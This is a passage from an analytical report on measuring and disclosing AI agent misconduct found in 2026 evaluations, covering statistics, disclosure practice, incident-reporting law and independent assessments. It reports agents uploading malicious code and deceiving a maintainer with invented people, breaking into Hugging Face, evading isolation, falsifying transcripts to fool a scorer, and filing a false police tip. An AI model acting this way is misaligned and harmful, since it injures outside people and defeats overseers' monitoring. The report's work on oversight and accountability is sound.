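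Suppose, as an extreme case, that one Mythos 5 run started the misconduct and the other eight would have stayed within the limits if they had not found what it left behind. Setting those eight aside leaves one run in 35, which is exactly Sol's figure, so the apparent sevenfold difference between the models would disappear. The true effect may well be smaller, since agents can also misbehave without help, but a wider interval from the same formula would not show its size. To measure it, an investigator would have to trace which runs found the leftover material, then repeat the test with each agent properly isolated.

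AISI's runs covered two cyber ranges, and some of the prompts were faulty. Even if isolation had made the runs independent, 21% would be the rate only for that mixture, and a different share of faulty prompts could change it. The cybersecurity group Red Sky Alliance notes that AISI treats its figure as a count, not a rate, which is the safer description.

The choice of what to count matters too. In its July review of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. That is one run in about 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs or so. Four runs of one flawed exercise provide less information about a model's general behaviour than four different exercises would.

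### What a clean record can prove

A result of zero failures also needs a confidence interval. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the true rate. This approximation is called the rule of three.

In the 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues created, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in 500. The rule of three puts the upper limits at 1% and 0.6%. However, the researchers ran each scenario three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5, and repeated runs of one scenario may tend to turn out alike. A standard correction gives the effective number of runs:

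effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of repeats per scenario and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, Opus 5.5's 300 runs count as only 150 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to 2%. If repeats always have the same result, each model has in effect 100 runs and an upper limit of 3%, so GPT-5.5's additional runs add no information.

Although both records are clean, GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack without trying to deliver it, while Opus 5.5 did not go that far. The rule of three doesn't account for such near misses, or for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

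A clean record over very few runs is weak evidence. The five other models in AISI's original test stayed within the limits, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. To show that a model attacks outsiders less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 30,000 clean, independent runs, each possibly lasting many hours. Counting clean runs alone is therefore a poor way to rule out rare but serious conduct, and evaluators also need to search for the conditions that make it more likely.

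### The case against anecdotes

A year before these incidents, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argued that research on scheming was repeating the mistakes of an earlier field. All 12 researchers behind the paper worked at AISI.

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But the researchers mostly noted the feats that impressed them, without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, later documented every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He saw on the recordings that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Much of Nim's signing also looked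 like an attempt to get food by repeating whatever signs might work. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. A well-known example is a report that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

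Summerfield and colleagues also make a more technical criticism, that some studies lack controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers took this as evidence that models can hide their abilities strategically, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. Another study found that models cheated at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may simply be bad moves.

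They also object to experiments whose results are alarming mainly because of the story. For example, a model given two conflicting goals, one of which is to shut itself down, may waver between them, and a researcher may then report that it resists shutdown. Nobody would worry about the same wavering if the conflict were over which of two desserts to recommend.

Finally, they criticise mentalistic language, which attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to a model without enough evidence. They argue that a researcher who says a model deceived somebody should show both that the model gave false information and that it privately had an accurate account of the facts.

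Some of this criticism does not apply to the 2026 incidents. No researcher suggested that an agent should attack an outsider, and the evaluators were trying to measure something else. The replays compared edited and unedited evidence, which is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Järviniemi and colleagues print striking transcript excerpts, but label them as cherry-picked and report how often each kind of behaviour occurred.

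Summerfield and colleagues objected to a well-known blackmail experiment partly because it closed off the model's other options. AISI's faulty prompts may have accidentally had a similar effect, so the incident is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has an acceptable way to finish its task.

Their test for deception also separates two claims about Mythos 5. The model created the fake identities itself, so its transcript contains the true account alongside the false one it gave the maintainer. An assessor can call that deception without deciding whether the model believed the maintainer was real. The claim that it lied in its own reasoning when it called the maintainer simulated would need evidence of a second, accurate account, and so far that evidence is inconclusive. "Motivated reasoning", the explanation that Järviniemi and colleagues favour, falls somewhere between these two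 claims. They have measured a bias towards conclusions that let the task continue. They suspect that training rewarded this bias, but they describe their evidence for this as indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Defenders of anecdotes reply that a single case is enough when the concern is the worst that could happen. Summerfield and colleagues agree that a case can draw attention to a risk, but they compare it to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out. One bad call might be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern would show which. The comparison works well for questions of motive and recurrence, but less well for whether the conduct occurred, because the opponent has lost the point either way. Similarly, a maintainer does not need a replication to establish that an agent tried to deceive them.

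### When the model says the world is simulated

In their October 2026 report, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model described its surroundings as simulated.

They argue that a model's statement that it is in a simulation is unreliable, because models have said this in real incidents, where it was false. OpenAI has also reported that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, even though this was real use. In AISI's simulated scenarios, a model often called an online service real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another. If a model makes the same claim in real and simulated settings, the claim does little to show which setting the model is in.

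One reasonable objection is that counting an attack in full would overstate the danger if the model correctly said that the test was simulated. This matters most for GPT-6 Astra, which usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of AISI's runs, and every other model did so in fewer than 10%.

The advice is compatible with this objection, because "important evidence" need not mean evidence of equal weight. The assessor can also weigh a run differently for different claims. If the model had good reason to think its target was fake, the assessor should give the run less weight when forecasting attacks on real people. The reduction should be smaller, or none, when judging whether the model exceeded its scope. Järviniemi and colleagues make this point about Astra, whose simulated attacks were still outside its assigned task. Discarding all such runs would also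 create a bad incentive, since a model could avoid any adverse finding by habitually writing that nothing is real.

AISI researchers warned against reading too much into models' behaviour in 2025 and against dismissing it in 2026. The earlier argument supports the later advice. Summerfield and colleagues caution that a chain of thought is only a partial guide to what produces a model's behaviour. An assessor who accepts this cannot treat a model's written remarks about a simulation as proof of either guilt or an innocent mistake.

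### Matching the proof to the decision

Some people want to relax the standard of evidence because the possible harm is so great. Summerfield and colleagues reject this, arguing that researchers who let the stakes influence their reading of the evidence invite groupthink and damage the field's credibility. They are right about the reading of the evidence. But a decision-maker can keep the same estimate of how likely a claim is to be true and still act on it at different levels of confidence, depending on the costs of being wrong. In the simplest case, it makes sense to act when the probability exceeds this threshold:

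threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a real danger would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 5% probability that the danger is real. If a false alarm would do four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 80%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely for an AI model, and people will disagree about them. Calculating the threshold this way is still useful because people have to argue about the harms openly instead of hiding the disagreement in their description of the evidence.

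Further inquiry should require the least proof. Reading more transcripts takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a continuing attack, and records may disappear while people wait for better evidence. One credible transcript or outside complaint should be enough. AISI went further on 28 July when it stopped the test and disabled internal access to its most capable models before it knew whether anything similar had happened in other runs. Those steps were easy to reverse. An inquiry can also grow in stages. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of a model's tendencies and the root cause could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

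A warning needs solid evidence that the conduct occurred and some reason to think that other people could be at risk. It does not need a rate or a motive, and waiting for either could leave people exposed. The warning should claim no more than the evidence supports. In its public account in August, AISI said that the behaviour was possible and sustained, but that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. A warning that Mythos 5 "attacks people in a fifth of its runs" would have been wrong, even though it used the same data.

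A decision to delay a release depends mainly on how often the behaviour would recur, so the upper end of the interval matters more than the best estimate. Suppose customers would give an agent 10 million tasks, and one in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, would resemble the situations in AISI's scenarios. A model that attempted no attacks in 300 independent runs could still have a true rate of 1%, which would mean ten attempted attacks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the attacks would be and what other safeguards would stop them.

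Delay also harms users, who lose the benefits of the model and may keep using an older one that behaves worse. But a delay can end as soon as better evidence arrives, so delaying doesn't require proof that the model would probably attack. After a serious incident, it is reasonable to expect the developer to show that the risk is low, because the developer can rerun the model and change its training, while an outside critic usually can't.

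A sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a contract, needs the strongest proof, much as courts demand more proof before they punish. Because a sanction falls on an organisation rather than a model, the facts that matter are which rule the organisation had to follow, what it knew about the risk and which precautions it controlled. Whether Mythos 5 privately doubted that its target was simulated has little bearing on whether Anthropic or AISI deserves a penalty. In AISI's incident, Anthropic had trained the model, but AISI had set up the test. The evidence that justified stopping the test within an hour would not be enough to divide the blame between them.

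## Giving notice of a finding

An assessor with good evidence of what a model did must decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Giving notice means telling the developer, the people affected or an authority about a finding, usually before publishing it. Each recipient needs different information. After the AISI incident, Anthropic needed transcripts to study why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, while the volunteer maintainer mainly needed to know that the people pressing for the code change did not exist. Other developers had reason to check their own models for the same behaviour.

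### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers face a similar decision when they find a flaw in a program. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the company responsible, which confirms it and prepares a patch. The researcher publishes once the patch is out or an agreed period ends. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The private period keeps attackers from learning about the flaw before users can protect themselves, and the deadline discourages the company from delaying the repair.

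This works best when the fault lies in a specific piece of code. A programmer can often change a few lines, repeat the attack and confirm that it fails. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there is usually no faulty line to replace. The developer can train the model further, add filters, change its instructions or restrict its tools, but these steps may only make the behaviour rarer. Anthropic's extra exercises about limits, for example, reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5 but did not eliminate it. Evidence that a repair has worked is also statistical, and it may take thousands of runs in which the behaviour does not appear.

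Coordinated disclosure is also harder when many companies have the same problem. Software companies that share a faulty component can look for it in their products, but two AI models may share a weakness without sharing any code, perhaps because their developers used similar data and training methods. For example, AISI saw models from both Anthropic and OpenAI carry out simulated attacks that the models acknowledged, when asked, would harm real people. If an assessor tells only one developer and publishes when that developer is ready, the others may have had no time to prepare. If a model's weights can be downloaded, nobody can recall the copies already in use.

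A private period makes even less sense for somebody an agent has already attacked, because that person may need to change passwords or look for damage the same day. For a similar reason, Project Zero shortens its usual period for software flaws to seven days when attackers are already exploiting them.

Finally, coordinated disclosure relies on a researcher who can publish if the company delays. Developers found many of the 2026 incidents in their own transcripts, so no outsider knew about them or could set a deadline.

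### A reporting system for AI flaws

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 researchers from 24 organisations, proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. Two of the researchers, Longpre and Appel, summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that outside researchers often don't know what to report, when or to whom, so many report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

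The proposal begins with a standard flaw report. The report identifies the system and the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies the flaw violates, and includes tags to help the developer set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the researcher should also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

Most of this form would be easy to complete for the AISI incident. The report would name Mythos 5, give the dates as 25 to 28 July, describe the malicious code and invented people, and cite GitHub's terms of service. It should also state that the agents had open internet access and that AISI had switched off the misuse filters. The frequency would be harder to report. The runs were not independent, so the figure of nine in 43 would need a warning. The instructions for reproducing the behaviour would have to use a simulation,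 because nobody should repeat the attack on a real maintainer.

Under the proposal, developers would publish rules of engagement stating what outside testers may do, and promise not to sue testers who follow them (a safe harbour). They would also create a reporting page where researchers could discuss flaws with the company anonymously. Longpre and Appel note that many companies offer only an email address. Some companies pay bounties for reports about their AI systems, but often only for security flaws. The proposal would extend these programmes to other safety problems.

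The researchers propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect several companies. It would pass each report to the relevant model developers, data suppliers, model-hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time.

A centre like this could warn a company's competitors without relying on the company to do so. But it would hold descriptions of many unrepaired flaws, which would make it an attractive target. It would also need enough independence to refuse a developer that kept asking for extensions. The proposed list of recipients leaves out the people a model has already harmed, so the system is better suited to reporting flaws than incidents.

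Bounties are the part of the proposal closest to existing practice. Anthropic has used HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to pay outsiders who find ways around its models' safeguards. OpenAI offered a reward in 2025 for bypassing its safeguards on biological and chemical information. These programmes cover narrow kinds of misuse, and Anthropic's began in 2024, before the proposal, so they are weak evidence that either company has adopted the proposal. Neither programme would pass a report to other developers.

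### Telling the people affected

AISI told GitHub about the agents' malicious activity before publishing its account of the incident. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left on the site and notified the users Mythos 5 had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Telling GitHub first helped because GitHub could reach account holders and take down material that other agents might reuse.

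According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on Thursday 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by Friday. It first notified the three organisations and the partner that had built the exercises on Monday 27 July, and published its account on Thursday 30 July.

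The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the break-ins. Without Anthropic's notice, they might never have known that somebody else had their credentials or data. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. It had also sent technical details of the malicious package to the team that runs the public package index. Publication can help reach people a developer cannot identify, such as the owners of other systems that installed the package.

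The company sent these notices soon after discovering the incidents, but not soon after the incidents occurred. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the fourth, from January, was not discovered until August. By September the company had notified all affected parties, but one had gone without a warning for at least six months.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in to its systems and locked the agents out on 13 July, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its test. The law firm Lowenstein notes that OpenAI made the connection roughly a week after the agents' reported escape, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A victim in this position can see the intrusion but can't know that it came from a test, so notice from the developer could save investigators from looking for a criminal group that doesn't exist.

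The false tip sent to Philadelphia police is a clearer case of late notice. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it on 18 July through the police department's website on unsolved murders. The model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing somebody who matched the description.

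The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before publishing a report on several such incidents. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic found the submission and nine passed afterwards. A stricter deadline for reporting known incidents would have saved at most nine days. To shorten the other 72, Anthropic would have had to monitor the model's activity more closely or restrict what it could submit. Nine days was still a long time to leave a false statement with the police, because if the tip had reached a detective, only Anthropic could have told the department that its witness was a language model.

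Some of the other incidents in the October report involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request.

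Two of them soon became known anyway. Philadelphia police spoke publicly about the tip, and a State Department official said a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to use a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

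An affected organisation may have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially while it is still repairing its systems. But if a developer leaves out the name and most of the details, outsiders have little chance of checking its claim that the harm was small. As a compromise, the developer could give the full record to an authority or outside assessor and publish the name later if the organisation agrees.

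### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
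- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The bar for catastrophic risk is very high. A California Assembly analysis describes it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

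In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. After a first report, the developer must provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days.

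| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
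| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. The Assembly's analysis describes California's limit as 15 days from the incident, but the statute, as published by CounselStack, counts from discovery. If the false tip had been a reportable incident, Anthropic would have missed a deadline counted from the incident by more than two months, but met one counted from discovery with six days to spare. Counting from the incident would give developers a stronger reason to look for problems, but it would also penalise a company for an event it could not reasonably have detected.

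A report to California is not public notice. People cannot obtain these reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state can share them with legislators and the governor, but may first remove material that companies describe as trade secrets. From 2027, the emergency office will produce its own report on the incidents it has been told about. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the person harmed, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes do.

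The White House took a less formal approach in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It called this process "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face. The statement also left "incident" undefined, so a developer could not tell whether a minor breach of a test's rules counted.

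### Whether internal testing counts

SB 53 applies to models that a developer uses only internally. An incident report must state whether the event was connected with internal use, and large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The reporting duty covers any critical safety incident involving one of the developer's models, so the developer would have to report an incident even if an outside evaluator such as AISI found it.

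The main obstacle is the level of harm. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that neither this incident nor similar cases disclosed by Anthropic and Meta triggered SB 53's disclosure rules.

The provision on deception leaves more room for argument. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Some agents also falsified parts of their transcripts to fool the scorer. A regulator would still have to decide whether a scorer is one of the developer's controls and whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. A material increase would be hard to establish because the falsifications METR found were small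 and easy to spot.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way for governments to learn about AI risks before settling on stricter rules. But if the year's best-documented incidents fall outside the law, the state has to learn about them from voluntary disclosures instead. Singer and colleagues say California will need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. They also describe the laws in New York and Illinois as similar to SB 53, so those states may face the same problem.

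OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the false tip or the visa applications, because the models used public forms. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, more than two weeks after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents.

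The European Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, so it fits the Hugging Face case more closely. However, most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the AI Act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the market. It would be easier to argue for a duty to report based on the small share of agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Even then, the harm would have to be serious enough to meet the Act's definition of an incident.

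American federal guidance published in October covers internal testing most directly. It comes from the national standards institute, NIST, with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. As Hoefer explains, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause.

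By this definition, OpenAI might have had an incident to report before its agents reached Hugging Face, because they had already got around the company's attempt to isolate them from one another. The guidance also covers near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, and provides channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies. It asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. In early July, by contrast, OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected service. The guidance is voluntary, however.

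Fuller reports also create legal risks for the companies that write them. A frank account of what failed, and when engineers knew, can help prevent another incident, but Hoefer points out that it can also help somebody suing or prosecuting the company. The Hugging Face break-in has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such protection makes more sense for reporting than for the underlying conduct, because a company could otherwise escape responsibility for a careless test by reporting it promptly.

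### How much detail to disclose

Telling the developer early makes a finding more accurate. The developer may have records that an outside assessor lacks, and it can point out mistakes before publication, often by reviewing a draft. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI's records helped METR check its estimated timeline. The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the behaviour before it can do much about it.

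Public notice can prompt other companies to examine their own records. Anthropic began its July review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and within a day it had found three incidents it had not known about. This is good evidence for disclosing the basic facts quickly. If OpenAI had waited for a full explanation, Anthropic would also have notified the victims of its own incidents later.

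Giving notice quickly is riskier when an assessor tries to explain why a model acted as it did. Anthropic's July statement correctly reported that its models had broken into real systems, but the company later withdrew its claim that the main cause was operational. An early notice can avoid this problem by reporting what the model did, which systems were affected and what people should do, while leaving the explanation open.

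The case for withholding the exact test is stronger. If an assessor gives a developer the prompts and scenario that produced a behaviour, the developer can train the model on them until the behaviour disappears. The model may then have learned a general lesson, or only how to respond to that scenario, and the assessor can't tell which from a good score on the same test. Publishing the test creates a similar problem even if nobody intends to cheat, because developers collect training data from the internet and may pick up the test.

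Anthropic's experience with its own published tests shows why this matters. In 2025 it described scenarios in which leading models resorted to blackmail. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the company then changed its safety training, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation. But in later research with new scenarios, Anthropic described agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, also sent the false tip to Philadelphia police.

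None of this proves that Anthropic trained its models on the exact test. The improvement on blackmail may be real, and the false tip was a different kind of misconduct, so it does not contradict the score. But the score gives little assurance about other harmful acts. Even for blackmail, it is hard to know how much the score means unless someone also tests the models on blackmail scenarios Anthropic has never seen.

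An assessor can allow for this by writing more scenarios than it discloses. Suppose a model falsifies records in 40% of runs across 20 scenarios. The assessor gives the developer ten of the scenarios, with full transcripts, and keeps the other ten. If the rate after retraining is 2% on the disclosed scenarios but 30% on the others, the repair was mostly specific to what the developer saw. If both rates fall to 2%, the assessor has much better evidence of a general change. The hidden scenarios need different settings and wording, or the model might recognise the assessor's style. They also become less useful with repeated use, since a developer that learns the score after each attempt can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

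Evaluators can disclose an incident while keeping some tests back. The people affected should receive everything relevant to their systems, and the developer should receive the original transcript and enough examples to study the behaviour. The public account can describe the conduct and the test conditions but leave out methods that would help an attacker.

Publishing a full transcript is a harder choice. Anthropic released the transcript of Mythos 5 uploading its malicious package so that others could build on Anthropic's analysis, and outside researchers can now check that analysis against the record. But future models may encounter the transcript in training and recognise the test if it is repeated, so evaluators will need new scenarios to test for the same behaviour. They will also need their own scenarios whenever the developer discovers a behaviour first, because the developer already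 has the original test and can train against it.

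## Safeguards for outside assessments

An outside assessor usually works on terms set by the developer, which decides whether to grant access, controls the model and the transcripts, and often has a contractual right to remove material from the assessor's report. An honest finding can still mislead if the assessor never saw the relevant records, or if readers don't know what the developer removed. In 2026, METR assessed several companies under different terms and described those terms in its reports, which show how much the terms matter.

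### METR's terms in 2026

METR's pilot risk report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. The Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI followed in the summer.

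In autumn 2026, METR published three assessments of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of the company's August report on its own models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) used the same inside access to check another part of the August report.

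| Work | Access | Developer's power over publication | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot risk report, four companies | Internal models, chains of thought, non-public evidence | Could withhold non-public evidence | Nothing important, except where the report notes it |
| Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Some details and verbatim reasoning; nothing else important, except where noted |
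| Misalignment review, Anthropic | The company's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI research, Anthropic | Eleven weeks on site, about 15 interviews, internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Automated-research review, Anthropic | Private version of the risk report, plus data from the assessment above | Could redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction important to its conclusions |

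Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the assessment of its research but nothing from the misalignment review, even though it had more power over the misalignment review than over any other. This is probably because the misalignment review relied on a single document and contained few secrets, while the research assessment used a great deal of confidential data. A statement that the developer removed nothing may therefore mean only that the assessor saw little that the developer would want to remove.

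METR has also been looking into the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic discovered the fourth in August while assembling transcripts for METR. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts up to 5 November, includes no report on these incidents. The list also leaves out the Hugging Face report, so the omission is only weak evidence that METR had not published a report on the incidents. The most detailed account of them comes from Anthropic itself.

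### Scope and access

The Hugging Face inquiry addressed seven agreed questions, including the order of events, how the agents worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their transcripts. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. METR explains that the scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated and the repairs it planned. The inquiry could therefore establish much more about the agents' conduct than about OpenAI's.

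On 28 July, the day before its researchers arrived at OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an inquiry needs. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wanted them to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

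OpenAI's terms fell well short of this. The researchers could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own staff couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model was a sensible precaution, but it meant the researchers couldn't replay the attack as Anthropic had replayed its own incidents. OpenAI could have kept a copy in a secure facility and let only investigators use it.

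The original plan gave the researchers only two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data. If OpenAI had kept to the plan, METR would have had transcripts covering less than a third of the attack and would not have known that agents had successfully falsified some of them. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but nothing in the published terms obliged it to offer them. A better agreement would let investigators keep asking for records until they had accounted for a set share of the known activity. The researchers could already measure that share by checking random samples of board messages.

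Anthropic gave METR much more time to assess its research than the three Hugging Face investigators had, who spent 18 days on site. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October, or nearly 140 working days.

Seeing the private version of a company's report can also change what a reviewer notices. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"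 would have told readers more, a criticism it could not have made from the public version alone.

METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact METR's work, but METR was evidently still willing to disagree with the company in public.

### Money and dependence

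METR took no fee for the Hugging Face inquiry or for its assessment of Anthropic's research, but it did accept free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face case. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies developing the most advanced models.

METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The $400,000 of free model use is about 0.6% of that sum, so METR could probably have paid for the Hugging Face analysis itself. Doing so would have removed one reason to doubt its independence.

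Access is harder to replace, because no donor can buy a company's internal transcripts. Adan and colleagues say free credits give an evaluator only partial control over its resources because the provider can withdraw them, whereas the evaluator controls a grant for as long as it lasts. They also cite earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody asks them to.

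Government money can create a conflict of interest too. METR, which lists AISI among its funders, is due to review Mythos 5's attack on a volunteer maintainer during a test that AISI had set up. The funding does not disqualify METR, but its review should state how much AISI gives and who at METR decides what to write about AISI's part in the incident. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove.

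### Comment, redaction and veto

Letting a developer comment on a draft helps an assessor correct mistakes. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report covered structure, emphasis, clarity and tone as well as facts, and METR changed the text in response. Readers of the final report can't tell which changes made it more accurate and which made it gentler.

METR (2026) had dealt with this problem better in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and a later version that anticipated changes to the company's report, with an appendix on the differences between them. An assessor that does this can accept good corrections without readers having to trust the process.

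Redaction limits what readers can check. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim passages in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The paraphrasing matters most for findings about motive, because readers need an agent's exact words to judge its reasons.

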